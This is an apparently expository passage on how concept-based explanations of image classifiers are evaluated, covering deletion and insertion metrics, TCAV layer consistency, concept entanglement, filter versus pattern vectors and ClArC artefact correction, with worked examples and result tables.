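Insertion and deletion test whether an explanation has found what matters to the output. For deletion, a researcher removes parts of the image in order of their supposed importance and records the class probability p after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, where n is the number of steps:

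deletion = (1/n) × Σ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)/2, for k = 1 to n

A low deletion score is good, because removing the most important parts first should make the probability fall quickly. Insertion starts with everything removed and puts the parts back in the same order, so a high score is good.

Suppose a photograph of a ship has four regions. Explanation A ranks them in the order hull, sea, dock, sky, and explanation B ranks them in reverse.

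| Regions removed | Probability of "ship", A | Probability of "ship", B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A's four averages, 0.70, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, add up to 1.50, which divided by four gives a deletion score of 0.375. A is better than B, whose deletion score is 0.64. A's insertion score is the same as B's deletion score, because putting the hull back first retraces B's deletion curve in reverse.

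These numbers also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. If the researcher blurred the regions instead of painting them grey, more of the ship might remain recognisable. A's probabilities could then be 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30, which would raise its deletion score from 0.375 to 0.625 even though the explanation is the same. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how this choice affects the scores of explanation methods. With a vision transformer, a researcher can avoid choosing a replacement by leaving patch tokens out of the sequence, since attention works with any number of tokens, but the model may never have seen an image with missing patches in training.

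A network can also use the absence of a concept. *What is Missing?* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to movement from left to right only if there is no movement from right to left. Adding the absent concept to the image can reveal this dependence, but deletion cannot, because there is nothing to remove. However, the paper acknowledges that nobody can insert or remove a concept in a natural image without disturbing its context.

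Insertion and deletion scores can be computed on different outputs. Goldberg and colleagues measure how well an image's tokens match a target vector for the concept, so their scores test whether a map explains the concept's presence. A low deletion score in their experiments does not show whether the map explains the prediction of a class such as "ship".

### Deleting concepts from activations

C-deletion and C-insertion apply the same procedure to concepts inside the network. A concept method first rewrites an activation a as a sum:

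a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ

where vᵢ is a concept vector and uᵢ is its strength in this image. C-deletion sets the strengths to zero one at a time, starting with the concept that the explanation ranks highest. After each step, the researcher runs the rest of the network and records the class score. C-insertion starts with all the strengths at zero and restores them. The scores are again areas under the curves.

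This avoids editing the image, but the sum is only an approximation. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tried an erasure method that rebuilds an image's embedding, the activation just before the classification head, from a few concept vectors. In VGG19, a convolutional network, the rebuilt embedding often led to a different class before they had erased anything, so they dropped the method for that network. Researchers should therefore start a C-deletion curve from the rebuilt activation and check that this activation still gives the original class.

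Removing one concept from an activation can also lower the score of another if their vectors point in similar directions. Take an activation (2, 1), a "sea" vector (1, 0) and a "ship" vector (0.6, 0.8). The activation's score for each concept is its dot product with that concept's vector, which is 2 in both cases. Subtracting the "sea" part leaves (0, 1), which lowers the "sea" score to 0 but also lowers the "ship" score to 0.8. If the logit for "ship" falls, either concept could be the cause. Canizales and colleagues propose a method that sets one score to zero and keeps the others fixed, which here gives (0, 2.5). This keeps the "ship" score at 2 but raises the activation's second number from 1 to 2.5, and perhaps no real image produces such an activation.

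C-deletion also cannot confirm that a concept has the right name, because erasing a direction changes the output if the direction overlaps with what the classifier measures, whatever the direction is called. Some of the most widely applicable explanations that Canizales and colleagues found were odd, including "fairy" for satellite images of annual crops and a set for ships that contains "sausage" along with "boat", "wreck" and "sea".

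When only linear operations follow a layer, removing concept i lowers the logit by uᵢ(w · vᵢ), where w holds the weights for the class, no matter which concepts have already been removed. A method that ranks concepts by this product therefore gets the lowest possible C-deletion score for the logit. That ranking is correct for the layer, but the score doesn't measure how well the method works earlier in the network.

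### Concepts that remain after their pixels are gone

Canizales and colleagues also compared the two kinds of deletion. They first looked for the smallest sets of concepts that change the predicted class when erased from the embedding, such as "sea" and "freight" for a ship, or "racks" (antlers) and "wildlife" for a deer. Then they used an image generator to remove the same concepts from the photographs, usually leaving a white background, though in some ship pictures they replaced the sea with dirt or grass.

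The networks still gave 96% of the edited images their original class. When the researchers compared the new embeddings with the concept vectors, the removed concepts still had positive scores. They conclude that vision encoders may infer a concept from its context even after its pixels are removed.

The 96% figure is weak evidence on its own. The ship was still in the picture, so "ship" was still the right answer, and the predicted class can stay the same even when its logit falls a lot. The positive scores are more interesting, but they may have another explanation. The concept vectors came from CLIP's text encoder, and captions often mention ships and the sea together, so the vector for "sea" may respond to the ship itself. The experiment used CLIP and two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, so it does not show that the effect is specific to transformers.

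Pixel deletion tests can understate how much a network relies on a concept. Suppose that a network uses an internal "sea" direction to recognise ships, and that the hull alone is enough to activate it. Painting out the water might lower the probability of "ship" from 0.90 to only 0.88, while erasing the direction might lower it to 0.50. A flat deletion curve therefore suggests that the network depends little on the deleted pixels, but it is not enough to show that the network ignores the concept.

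Deleting patch tokens inside the network can mislead in a similar way, as Wang and Lu (2026) found in *Inference Dynamics*. They took images with a known visual cue, such as a water background behind a bird, and made matching versions without it. They kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the logit of the predicted class. Then they ran the original image and, at one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the matching version. Their score is the share of the cue's effect that this removes:

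W = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − logit without the cue)

If the logit is 8 with the cue and 5 without it, a replacement that lowers it to 5.5 has a W of 0.83, and one that lowers it to 7.7 has a W of 0.1.

In ViT-B/16, replacement typically stopped working at 57% of the network's depth for the bird images and 62% for a set of car images. By then the cue's influence had spread beyond its original location. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern slightly deeper in the network. A researcher who removed a concept from the patch tokens at its original location at layer 9 of 12 could therefore see almost no effect, even though removing it from the image would lower the logit.

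### Explanations change with the concept images

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much an explanation depends on the probe dataset, the labelled images that define the concepts. They explained the same ResNet18 scene classifier once with ADE20k and once with Pascal.

Concept explanations can change with the dataset that supplies the concept labels. One simple method predicts a network's output from these labels. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also important for cornfields. Another method, Network Dissection, names each neuron after the concept whose masks it matches best. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two datasets. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Network Dissection accepts matches with scores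 as low as 0.04, so a neuron can be named after a concept even when the overlap is very small.

For TCAV, they fitted CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets. On average, a CAV gave a random image with the concept a higher score than a random image without it about 90% of the time. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. The similarity for "rock" was slightly negative.

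This is strong evidence that a CAV reflects its example images as well as the network. It does not prove that TCAV scores would differ as much, since a network can hold the same information in several directions and two different CAVs may affect a class similarly. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing probe images that resemble the network's training data. That would make the "dog" in the cornfield less likely but would also preserve any misleading associations in the training data.

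A CAV's accuracy also depends on the negative images used to fit it. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and fitted CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for. With random images as negatives, the CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. CAVs for rulers and dark image borders reached 80% to 90%, perhaps because these are simpler to detect. An auditor who sees low accuracy could wrongly conclude that the network does not represent a medical concept, when the choice of negative images is part of the cause.

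Ramaswamy and colleagues also question the concepts themselves. One explanation for "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub", all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". They argue that a network is unlikely to recognise a room through objects that it recognises less well than the room. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't rule the explanation out, because several unreliable clues can together give a reliable answer.

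### The search for a common benchmark

In their 2024 survey, Lee and colleagues mention that how to evaluate concept methods is unsettled, and they link this to the wider difficulty of defining meaningful metrics for explanations. *CBX-Bench* (2026) reports that explanations from concept bottleneck models still lack a widely accepted benchmark checked against human judgement. Papers often introduce their own measures instead. *CE-FAM* (2025), for example, presents a concept method and a new metric for the accuracy of its concept regions. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers with convolutional networks under controlled conditions, but it tests attribution methods, which score parts of the input and do not name concepts.

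*CBX-Bench* proposes a common standard for comparing explanations from models with different concept lists, without needing labels for the concepts. A group of multimodal language models judges the explanations, and the paper checks this procedure against 2,700 human judgements of 900 comparisons, covering three models and three datasets. This could make results easier to compare, but people can prefer an explanation because it sounds sensible, even if it doesn't describe what the model did.

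A stricter test is whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran this test in a study with 125 participants. People given explanations made of eight concepts predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% for people given example images. Because individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 and 30 percentage points, the researchers saw little or no advantage in the concepts. Longer explanations were also harder to use. Participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the list had eight entries, but 57% when it had 32.

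## The Elements experiments: three ways a concept vector misleads

Nicolson and colleagues built the Elements dataset to check TCAV on classes they had defined themselves. Each image measures 256 by 256 pixels and contains four objects. Every object has a colour, a shape and a texture, and its size, brightness and position vary. The simple version of the dataset has three colours, four shapes and three textures. Each combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". This gives 69 classes, and an image can belong to several.

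A small convolutional network with six layers reached 99.98% accuracy on new images from the standard version of Elements, which has more colours and shapes. It could hardly do this without using the right properties. To recognise striped triangles, detecting stripes and a triangle isn't enough, because the stripes may be on a square. Colour doesn't help, because striped triangles are equally likely to be red, green or blue. A correct explanation of "striped triangles" should therefore give high scores to "stripes" and "triangle" but not to "red".

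Nicolson and colleagues argue that, because Elements has a class for every combination of properties, an accurate network must represent the individual concepts in a linearly separable form. But the network could instead have a separate detector for each combination. Elements therefore gives good evidence about which concepts should matter to a class, but weaker evidence about whether "stripes" has its own direction in the network's activations.

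### When layers disagree

An analyst who runs TCAV has to choose a layer, and usually hopes that the choice won't change the answer. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activation a₁ at one layer into the activation a₂ at a later layer. If v₁ and v₂ are the CAVs for stripes at these layers, Nicolson and colleagues call them consistent when

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

for every image. In other words, adding stripes at the earlier layer has the same effect as adding them at the later one. The consistency error measures how far two vectors are from this:

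consistency error = ‖f(a₁ + v₁) − (a₂ + v₂)‖

The experiments scaled each vector to 1% of the average activation length at its layer so that the changed activations stayed realistic.

They prove that two consistent vectors can exist only if f has the form

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

where M is a matrix, b is a constant and g is a function that repeats after each step of v₁. Such a step leaves g unchanged, so it always changes the output by Mv₁, which is then the only possible v₂. A repeating function sounds exotic, but g may also be a function that doesn't change along v₁ at all. In practice, the condition means that a step along v₁ must have the same effect on the later layer for every image.

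Ordinary networks break this condition because they contain nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the ReLU's output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves it at 0, so no single v₂ can match both changes.

The experiments agree with the theory. For "striped" in a late layer of a ResNet-50, the consistency error was lower than for random vectors, but it stayed above zero even when the researchers adjusted v₂ to minimise it. They suggest that CAVs from different layers represent different parts of the same concept. When they generated images to match the CAVs for "car", the earlier layers gave box-like shapes and the later ones gave recognisable sections of cars.

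TCAV scores can still agree when the vectors are inconsistent, because a score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured how often the scores conflict. Their layer-consistency score is

S = |2(p − 0.5)|

where p is the share of layers at which the TCAV score is above the null, the average score of random CAVs. If all eight layers are on the same side of the null, S is 1. A six-to-two split gives 0.5, and an even split gives 0.

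| | Elements | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a class and a concept | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer-consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Complete disagreement (score of 0) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

The ImageNet test used eight layers. The mean was 0.868, whereas eight coin flips would average 0.27, so the layers agree much more than they would by chance. A mean of 0.868 implies that about 93% of layers are on the majority side, so an analyst who tests a single layer will usually get the majority result. For some concepts, however, the result depends on which layer is tested.

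"Cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer of the Elements network and a negative influence at the next, although the CAVs for shapes were more than 93% accurate at each layer. An object can't be both a cross and a square, so the negative score is more plausible. ImageNet doesn't allow such a check. Near the end of the ResNet-50, stripes seemed to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while earlier layers showed no sensitivity. The network may only start to use stripes for these classes in its later layers, but TCAV scores also tend to become more extreme near the output, whatever the concept.

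Some of the disagreement between layers may also be noise. As Schnoor and colleagues point out, extra images don't stabilise the score of a concept with almost no influence, so its scores at two layers can fall on opposite sides of the null even if the concept means the same thing at both. Nicolson and colleagues reduce this problem by considering only significant scores.

### How "red" gets a high score for striped triangles

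To study entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, every red object was a triangle, but triangles could also be green or blue. In the third, every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red.

They then compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" by cosine similarity. The similarity was zero or negative when colour and shape were independent, and slightly positive when all red objects were triangles. When the two properties always occurred together, the CAVs were nearly as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

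This affected the TCAV scores for "striped triangles". In the network trained on independent colours and shapes, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the network trained on data in which all red objects were triangles, "red" also had a high score, even though colour isn't part of the class definition.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for "red" is misleading. The network detected striped triangles in all 2,374 of the 5,000 test images that contained them, so it can't require a striped triangle to be red. But it could still use red as extra evidence. In this version of the data, a red striped object is always a striped triangle, so using colour would never cause a mistake. A simple test would be to show the network a red striped square and see whether the logit for "striped triangles" rises. Without such a test, the high score could come from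 an entangled CAV, from real use of colour, or from both.

The concept images probably explain much of the entanglement. Each "red" example contained four red objects, in combinations of shape and texture that occurred in the dataset, so when only triangles could be red, all the "red" examples showed red triangles. A linear classifier can then separate these from random images partly by their shape. The same thing happens with photographs. In the ResNet-50, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the example photographs of hedges also showed a path or a road.

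A CAV can also be entangled with the absence of other concepts. In Elements, the CAVs for different colours had negative cosine similarities, so the vector for "red" also represented "not green" and "not blue". A high score for "red" might then partly reflect green and blue lowering the logit. Nicolson and colleagues think the network learned to treat the colours as mutually exclusive. However, the way they fitted the CAVs could produce the same pattern, because the negative set contained objects of all colours and a direction from the average image towards red also leads away from green and blue. Three vectors of equal length that sum to zero and are equally far apart have pairwise cosine similarities of −0.5, while for six such vectors the value is −0.2. This would fit the weaker negative similarities they found in the six-colour version.

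One response is to separate the vectors after fitting them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds a penalty that pushes the CAVs of correlated concepts towards right angles with each other. The method is also designed to keep each CAV pointing towards its own concept. The paper tests this on photographs of faces, where beards and neckties often appear together, and on FunnyBirds. With the adjusted vectors, removing one concept from the activations of a convolutional network had less effect on related concepts. This should help when some images show a beard without a necktie, but it can't find the right directions when red and triangle always occur together, because the images then give no way to tell the two apart.

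### CAVs that depend on location

A CAV for "striped" may really mean "striped on the left". For a convolutional network, Nicolson and colleagues rearrange the flattened CAV into the layer's grid of positions, with D channels at each, and calculate its length at every position:

spatial norm at (i, j) = √(v²ᵢⱼ₁ + v²ᵢⱼ₂ + … + v²ᵢⱼD)

If the norm is close to zero at some position, the activations there contribute almost nothing to the concept sensitivity. A large norm means they can contribute, but how much they do also depends on the gradient.

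When the concept images had stripes or red objects only on one side, the norms were highest on that side. With photographs, the researchers got a similar effect by greying out either the middle or the edges. When the location of the concept varied freely, the norms were uniform when averaged over many CAVs, but each negative set produced a CAV with its own pattern of high and low norms. An analyst who fits a single CAV may therefore get one that gives more weight to part of the image by chance.

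Location-dependent CAVs can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, TCAV gave high scores to "striped left" and "triangle left", while the scores for "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from the null. The network's response to a concept therefore depended on the concept's location. This was expected, since classifying these images correctly requires using location, but it shows that the method can detect such a dependence. The same test might show whether a medical classifier treats a clinical sign differently at the edge of an image, when its location shouldn't matter.

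Nicolson and colleagues say that they can't use spatial norms to visualise a transformer's CAVs. A CAV fitted to the [CLS] vector has no grid of positions to display. For a CAV fitted to all the patch tokens, an analyst could calculate a norm for each token and arrange the norms in a 14 by 14 grid. But a large norm would not reliably show where the concept is in the image, because attention mixes information between tokens.

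They could still compare TCAV scores for different locations. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on the version of Elements with location-dependent classes. The scores for the left and right versions of a concept differed, but much less than in a ResNet-50.

This shows that location-dependent CAVs can exist in a vision transformer, but the smaller difference is harder to interpret. The transformer might represent stripes similarly wherever they are and encode their location separately, or its CAVs might be worse at capturing location. The transformer had to use location somehow, because the classes required it. Nicolson and colleagues call the result preliminary. They did not measure consistency errors or test the red triangles in the transformer, so their numbers for layer disagreement and entanglement apply only to convolutional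 networks.

### A check on skin lesions

To see how much these problems matter in practice, Nicolson and colleagues followed an earlier study that used CAVs to explain a skin-cancer classifier. Their melanoma classifier, a ResNet-50, reached an AUC of 0.91, so it scored a random melanoma higher than a random non-melanoma lesion 91% of the time. They fitted CAVs for twelve medical concepts labelled by experts, such as regular and irregular streaks. They also labelled three possible confounders themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

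The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, although the TCAV results for the medical concepts looked good at first. The results were mostly consistent across layers, and irregular structures had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

Replacing random negative images with ones that lacked the sign made the medical CAVs more accurate, though still only 60% to 75%. But it also often made the CAVs for opposite concepts the most similar to each other. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative similarity with everything else. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect it arose because the opposite concepts shared a negative set.

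This could happen if the negative images contain no streaks. Images with regular streaks and images with irregular streaks would then both differ from the negatives by having streaks, so each CAV may partly represent the presence of streaks, whatever their form. To study irregularity, an analyst could use irregular streaks as the concept set and regular streaks as the negative set. But the resulting score would compare the two and wouldn't show whether either one raises the melanoma logit.

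The CAVs for the confounders were more accurate, but their spatial norms revealed a flaw in the examples. The norms for "dark borders" were high only at the top of the image. When the researchers randomly flipped the concept images, the confounder CAVs became more accurate and more of their scores became significant, but the norms changed little.

The result for rulers was still unclear. The score was above the null at layer 3.4 and below it at layer 4.2, and the CAVs' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. The score at layer 4.2 deserves less weight because each CAV can score only 0 or 1 at that layer.

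Nicolson and colleagues recommend creating CAVs at several layers, checking that related concepts have the similarities one would expect, and plotting the spatial norms. They also warn that a positive TCAV score may come from an entangled concept. These checks take little effort, and in the skin-lesion case they exposed problems that the TCAV scores alone did not. It is still unclear what to conclude when the layers conflict, as they did for rulers.

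### Can one vector serve every layer?

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) combines the CAVs from all layers into one global vector. CAVs from different layers have different numbers of dimensions, so an autoencoder for each layer compresses them to a common size, such as 4,096 numbers. A second network pulls compressed vectors for the same concept together and pushes them away from vectors fitted to random images. A third network uses attention to fuse them. To test the fused vector, each layer's decoder converts it back into a CAV for that layer, which is then used in the usual TCAV calculation.

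The scores become much more stable. These are the results for zebras in GoogLeNet, where the spread is the standard deviation across layers:

| Concept | Mean score, TCAV | Mean score, GCAV | Spread, TCAV | Spread, GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| Dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |

The order of the concepts stays the same, and "striped" remains well ahead of "dotted". But the smaller spread is weak evidence that the method found a better concept vector, because the fusion network's training directly minimises it:

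loss = 3 × (variance of the TCAV scores across layers) + 1 × (change in the direction of the CAVs)

The second term keeps the new CAVs close to the ones before fusion. When He and colleagues left out the terms that preserve the original vectors, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer. The layers then agreed almost perfectly, but the scores no longer contained useful information about the concept.

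With equal weights on the two terms, the mean score for stripes was 0.841 and the spread was 0.172, almost as large as the original 0.185. Most of the improvement for this concept therefore depends on giving the variance more weight, and the zebra photographs don't show which weighting is right.

GCAV can help if one layer is an outlier. For instance, all three textures had high scores for zebras in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e, which makes that layer useless for comparing them. GCAV scores also changed less when the researchers altered the "dotted" images to make dots look important at one layer. The ordinary score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

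GCAV doesn't remove the inconsistency that Nicolson et al. described. The decoders still produce a different vector for each layer, and equal TCAV scores don't mean these vectors have equal effects on the network. He et al. don't report the consistency error, which would test this. Suppose a concept really raises a logit through one layer's representation and lowers it through another's, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. A method that changes both scores to 0.5 makes them agree but hides a difference the analyst needs to know about. GCAV is closer to a learned average than to a solution. Elements would be a good test, because researchers could check whether the agreed score was correct. So far, He et al. have tested GCAV only on convolutional networks.

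Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, offer a different explanation: much of the disagreement comes from the classifier that fits the CAV. They replace the usual support vector machine (SVM) with the difference between the average activations of the concept set and the negative set. To measure agreement, they subtract the gap between a layer's TCAV score and the score at the penultimate layer from 1, then average over concepts. In a ResNet-50, they found:

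| Layer | Skin lesions, SVM | Skin lesions, difference of averages | ImageNet, SVM | ImageNet, difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (last block) | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| 4.1 | 0.735 | 0.998 | 0.932 | 0.662 |
| 3.4 | 0.708 | 0.885 | 0.443 | 0.244 |

The agreement at layer 4.2 is perfect because this layer and the penultimate one must give the same score when they use the same images. The only step between them is averaging over positions, and averaging before or after subtracting the two sets gives the same result.

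The agreement at earlier layers is more informative, and for skin lesions it is much higher with the difference of averages. However, Aslam and colleagues used negative images that lacked the medical signs, and the same choice made opposite concepts look alike in the earlier skin-lesion check. Their CAVs may consistently detect streaks across layers without distinguishing regular streaks from irregular ones.

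On ImageNet, they tested stripes for several animal classes, and the SVM gave higher agreement than a difference of averages at layers 4.1 and 3.4. They suggest that a difference of averages may give a worse concept vector on more complex tasks, and recommend the SVM for those. But the SVM's agreement still fell to 0.443 at layer 3.4, so using it does not make the layers interchangeable.

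## Two ways to fit a concept vector: classifier weights and activation patterns

The choice between a classifier and a difference of averages affects the concept vector's direction as well as the agreement between layers. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's weights often diverge from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. TCAV needs that direction because concept sensitivity is meant to measure how a class score changes as the concept becomes stronger.

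### Predicting the label or predicting the activation

Pahde and colleagues call the classifier's weight vector a filter, a term from brain imaging. Let aᵢ be the activation for image i, and let tᵢ be 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Ridge regression, one of several ways to fit a filter, looks for the vector h and the number b that minimise

Σᵢ (tᵢ − h · aᵢ − b)² + λ‖h‖²

where λ keeps the weights small. This predicts the label from the activation. A pattern comes from the opposite regression, which predicts the activation from the label. It minimises

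Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − tᵢh − b‖²

where b is now a vector. The solution is

h = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄) / Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)²

where ā and t̄ are averages over all images. For yes/no labels this becomes very simple. Suppose that a share p of the n images shows the concept. Then tᵢ − t̄ is 1 − p for those images and −p for the rest. The top of the fraction becomes np(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, and the bottom becomes np(1 − p). Therefore

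h = m₁ − m₀

The pattern is the average activation of the concept images minus the average activation of the non-concept images. *FastCAV* (2025) instead subtracts the average over all the images from the concept average. This gives the same direction, because the overall average lies on the line between the concept and non-concept averages.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer's activation for each image is two numbers. The concept adds (1, 0) to the activation. Something unrelated, such as the brightness of the photograph, adds d × (1, 1), where d has mean 0 and variance 4. Each number also has independent noise with variance 0.04.

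Brightness has the same average in both sets of images, so it cancels in the difference of averages, and the pattern is (1, 0). But (1, 0) makes a poor detector because it gives each image the score t + d, and d varies much more than t. If d and the noise are normally distributed, this detector is right about 60% of the time.

The weights (1, −1) do much better. Their dot product with (1, 1) is 0, so brightness cancels, while the concept still raises the score by 1. This detector is right about 96% of the time. The best possible weights, (4.04, −4), point in almost the same direction, about 45 degrees away from the concept direction. These weights work well for detecting the concept despite the brightness, but they don't show how the concept changes the activation.

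This can reverse a TCAV result. If the class logit is a₁ + 2a₂, adding the concept raises it by 1. The filter, scaled to length 1, is about (0.71, −0.71), and the logit's sensitivity along it is 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71. This sensitivity is negative for every image, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the filter is generally proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the pattern, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The filter and the pattern point the same way when the activations vary equally in all directions. Conversely, an analyst who has a filter can estimate the pattern by calculating the covariance between each entry of the activation and the classifier's score.

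Filters also depend on the scale of the activations. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to the activations, the noise is equal in both entries, and the filter is also (1, 1). Multiplying the first entry by ten changes both the concept direction and the pattern to (10, 1). An unpenalised logistic regression then gives that entry a tenth of its previous weight, so the filter becomes (0.1, 1), about 79 degrees from the concept direction.

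Distractors also affect the pattern. In the brightness example, two sets of 50 images would typically differ by about 0.4 in their average d, so the pattern could be (1.4, 0.4) or (0.6, −0.4), which is 16 or 34 degrees off. More images reduce this error, as they do for other CAVs, but they don't remove error from entanglement. If the concept tends to appear in brighter photographs, so that d is 0.5 higher on average in the concept set, the pattern converges to (1.5, 0.5), which is 18 degrees off.

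### How well the vectors match the true direction

To measure the error in real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed pairs of images that differ only in the concept. They used three datasets:

- ISIC2019 has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images.
- The Pediatric Bone Age dataset has 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which the networks sorted into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the images in one group.
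- For FunnyBirds, they rendered ten new classes of bird, each defined by one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part.

For a pair of inputs, one with the concept and one without, the true direction is the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. The alignment score is the average cosine similarity between the CAV and these true directions. The experiments covered vision transformers and versions of the convolutional networks VGG, ResNet, ReXNet and EfficientNet.

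In VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's filter at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as the theory predicts. The pattern was also less affected than the filter when the researchers used fewer concept images or mislabelled some of them.

On the skin and X-ray data, the pattern also had the higher alignment in ViT and the related Swin Transformer. The transformer tests covered one layer near the output, so they don't show whether this holds for patch tokens in the middle of the network.

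The pattern has an advantage on the alignment score partly because the average of the true directions is itself a difference of averages, taken over matched pairs. That average is still a sensible standard for TCAV, which is meant to measure the effect of adding the concept. But close alignment with it isn't independent evidence that a difference of averages is the best definition of a concept vector.

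### The effect on TCAV scores

Pahde and colleagues then calculated TCAV scores for the part that defines each FunnyBirds class. The networks must use these parts, so the researchers expected scores far from 0.5. They reported the distance |TCAV score − 0.5|, which can't exceed 0.5. Patterns reached this maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while filters scored lower. For some wings in VGG16, noise in the filter made the total sensitivity negative.

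The measure is lenient because it treats scores of 0 and 1 as equally good, so a CAV that pointed the wrong way for every image would get the maximum value. In ResNet18, all types of CAV reached 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the network's sensitivity, which is spread over the whole image. A simpler explanation may be that any single CAV, even a random one, must score 0 or 1 after a ResNet's last block.

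On ordinary photographs, the choice may matter less than the two-dimensional example suggests. *Probing the Probes* fitted several types of vector for "dog" in a ResNet-50 and calculated TCAV scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The scores from different methods were strongly correlated and differed mostly by a small constant. Filters and patterns for the same concept were also surprisingly similar. Neither result shows that the vectors were right, because there is no known true direction for "dog" to compare them with.

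### Correcting a model with ClArC

A concept vector can also help to fix a network. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) uses a CAV to represent an artefact, such as a timestamp, and then reduces the network's reliance on it. The version that Pahde and colleagues tested, Right Reason ClArC, continues training with an extra penalty on the squared concept sensitivity:

loss = classification loss + λ × (∇hₖ(a) · v)²

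where hₖ is the rest of the network, as in TCAV, and v is the CAV. The penalty pushes the network towards a logit that doesn't change along v.

If v is wrong, the penalty can be low while the network still uses the artefact. In the brightness example, the logit a₁ + a₂ has zero sensitivity along the filter (1, −1), but adding the concept still raises the logit by 1. Penalising sensitivity along the pattern (1, 0) would push the weight on a₁ towards zero.

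The researchers trained networks on the altered data, applied the correction, and tested them on images that all had the artefact. The table gives the accuracy:

| Network | Artefact | No correction | SVM | Logistic regression | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| VGG16 | timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
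| ResNet-50 | timestamp | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | timestamp | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| ViT | brightness | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ViT | timestamp | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gain for VGG16 with timestamps was very large. In the vision transformer, the activation pattern was clearly better than the SVM but no better than logistic regression. The SVM correction made the timestamp problem worse, lowering accuracy from 0.67 to 0.61 and raising the share of the explanation that fell on the timestamp from 0.15 to 0.22.

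The pattern also had little advantage in the transformer on other measurements. After correction for brightness, the TCAV score's distance from 0.5, measured along the true direction, fell from 0.47 to 0.06 with the pattern and to 0.02 with logistic regression. For timestamps, it stayed at 0.25 with both. For band-aids, an artefact that occurs naturally in ISIC2019, accuracy was 0.82 with every method and without correction. These results support replacing the SVM in a vision transformer, but not the stronger claim that patterns are generally better than classifiers.

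According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the images used to fit the pattern usually need to come from a single class. If only melanomas have timestamps and the negative set contains harmless moles, the difference of averages also captures how melanomas differ from moles. The correction would then also suppress evidence that the network should use.

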